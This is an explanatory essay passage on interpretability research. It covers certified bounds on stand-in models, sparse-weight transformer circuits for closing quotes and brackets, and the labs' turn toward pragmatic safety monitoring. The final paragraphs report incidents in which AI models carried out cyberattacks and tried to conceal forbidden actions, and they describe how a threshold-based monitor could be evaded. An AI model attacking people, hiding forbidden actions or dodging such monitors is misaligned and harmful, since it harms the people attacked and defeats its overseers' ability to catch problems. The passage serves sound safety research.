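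The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging one box tends to enlarge the set of outputs from its block, so the next box may have to grow too. Enlarging a box also loosens the bound on the stand-in. Ladner and Althoff suggest spending more computation on tighter bounds or retraining parts of the model to be less sensitive, and leave both to future work.

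Even complete containment would not prove that the labels are correct. A small certified error means the features together closely reproduce the model's numbers, but it doesn't establish that a feature labelled "mold growth" responds to mold growth and nothing else, or that every dangerous concept has its own feature.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train the language model itself to have simple circuits, so that no stand-in is needed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller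 than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values at the opening mark, one that detects any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. This is close to a two-line program that finds the opening mark and then copies its type.

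A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its mechanism is readable but differs from the obvious program. An attention head averages a bracket detector over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2. After 100 tokens, the nested list averages 0.02, which is lower than the flat list's average after 10.

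In this simplified version, one threshold can separate flat from nested lists for all lengths from 50 to 99 tokens, but not from 50 to 100, because the average for a 100-token nested list falls to that of a 50-token flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the real model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. These failures are counterexamples, so a proof based on the circuit would have to state a limit on length.

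The evidence that these circuits are faithful is experimental. When the researchers fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model still did the task, and when they removed the circuit, performance collapsed. Hadad and colleagues showed how often circuits that pass this kind of test fail under small changes, although their networks process images and have ordinary weights.

Sparse weights might make a proof easier, as they did for binarized networks, because each neuron depends on few others and there are fewer error terms to add up. But attention still uses softmax, and a proof about the full model has to bound the effect of everything outside the circuit. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model.

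The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This evidence is also empirical. The paper also notes that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so an explanation that fits one task may not be enough for a proof about another.

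Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. To partly address this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. Early results suggest this is a promising way to study ordinary models, but the sparse model is another stand-in for the ordinary one, so applying a proof about it to the ordinary model would require a certified bound on the difference between them.

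### The labs' changing priorities

Some of the groups best placed to produce complete accounts of large models no longer make this their main aim. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described how Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving more immediate safety problems. A year later, Lindsey reported that a similar shift had taken place at Anthropic during 2026.

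Lindsey's reasons concern current models, which do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal values directly. Its team also investigates why models misbehaved in incidents that have included cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions.

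Such work can succeed without a full account of the model. A monitor is useful if it catches most problems, and an investigation may need to explain only one decision. But designers of monitors still have to consider worst cases. If a monitor treats features as either on or off, someone trying to evade it can look for wording that keeps the relevant feature just below the threshold.
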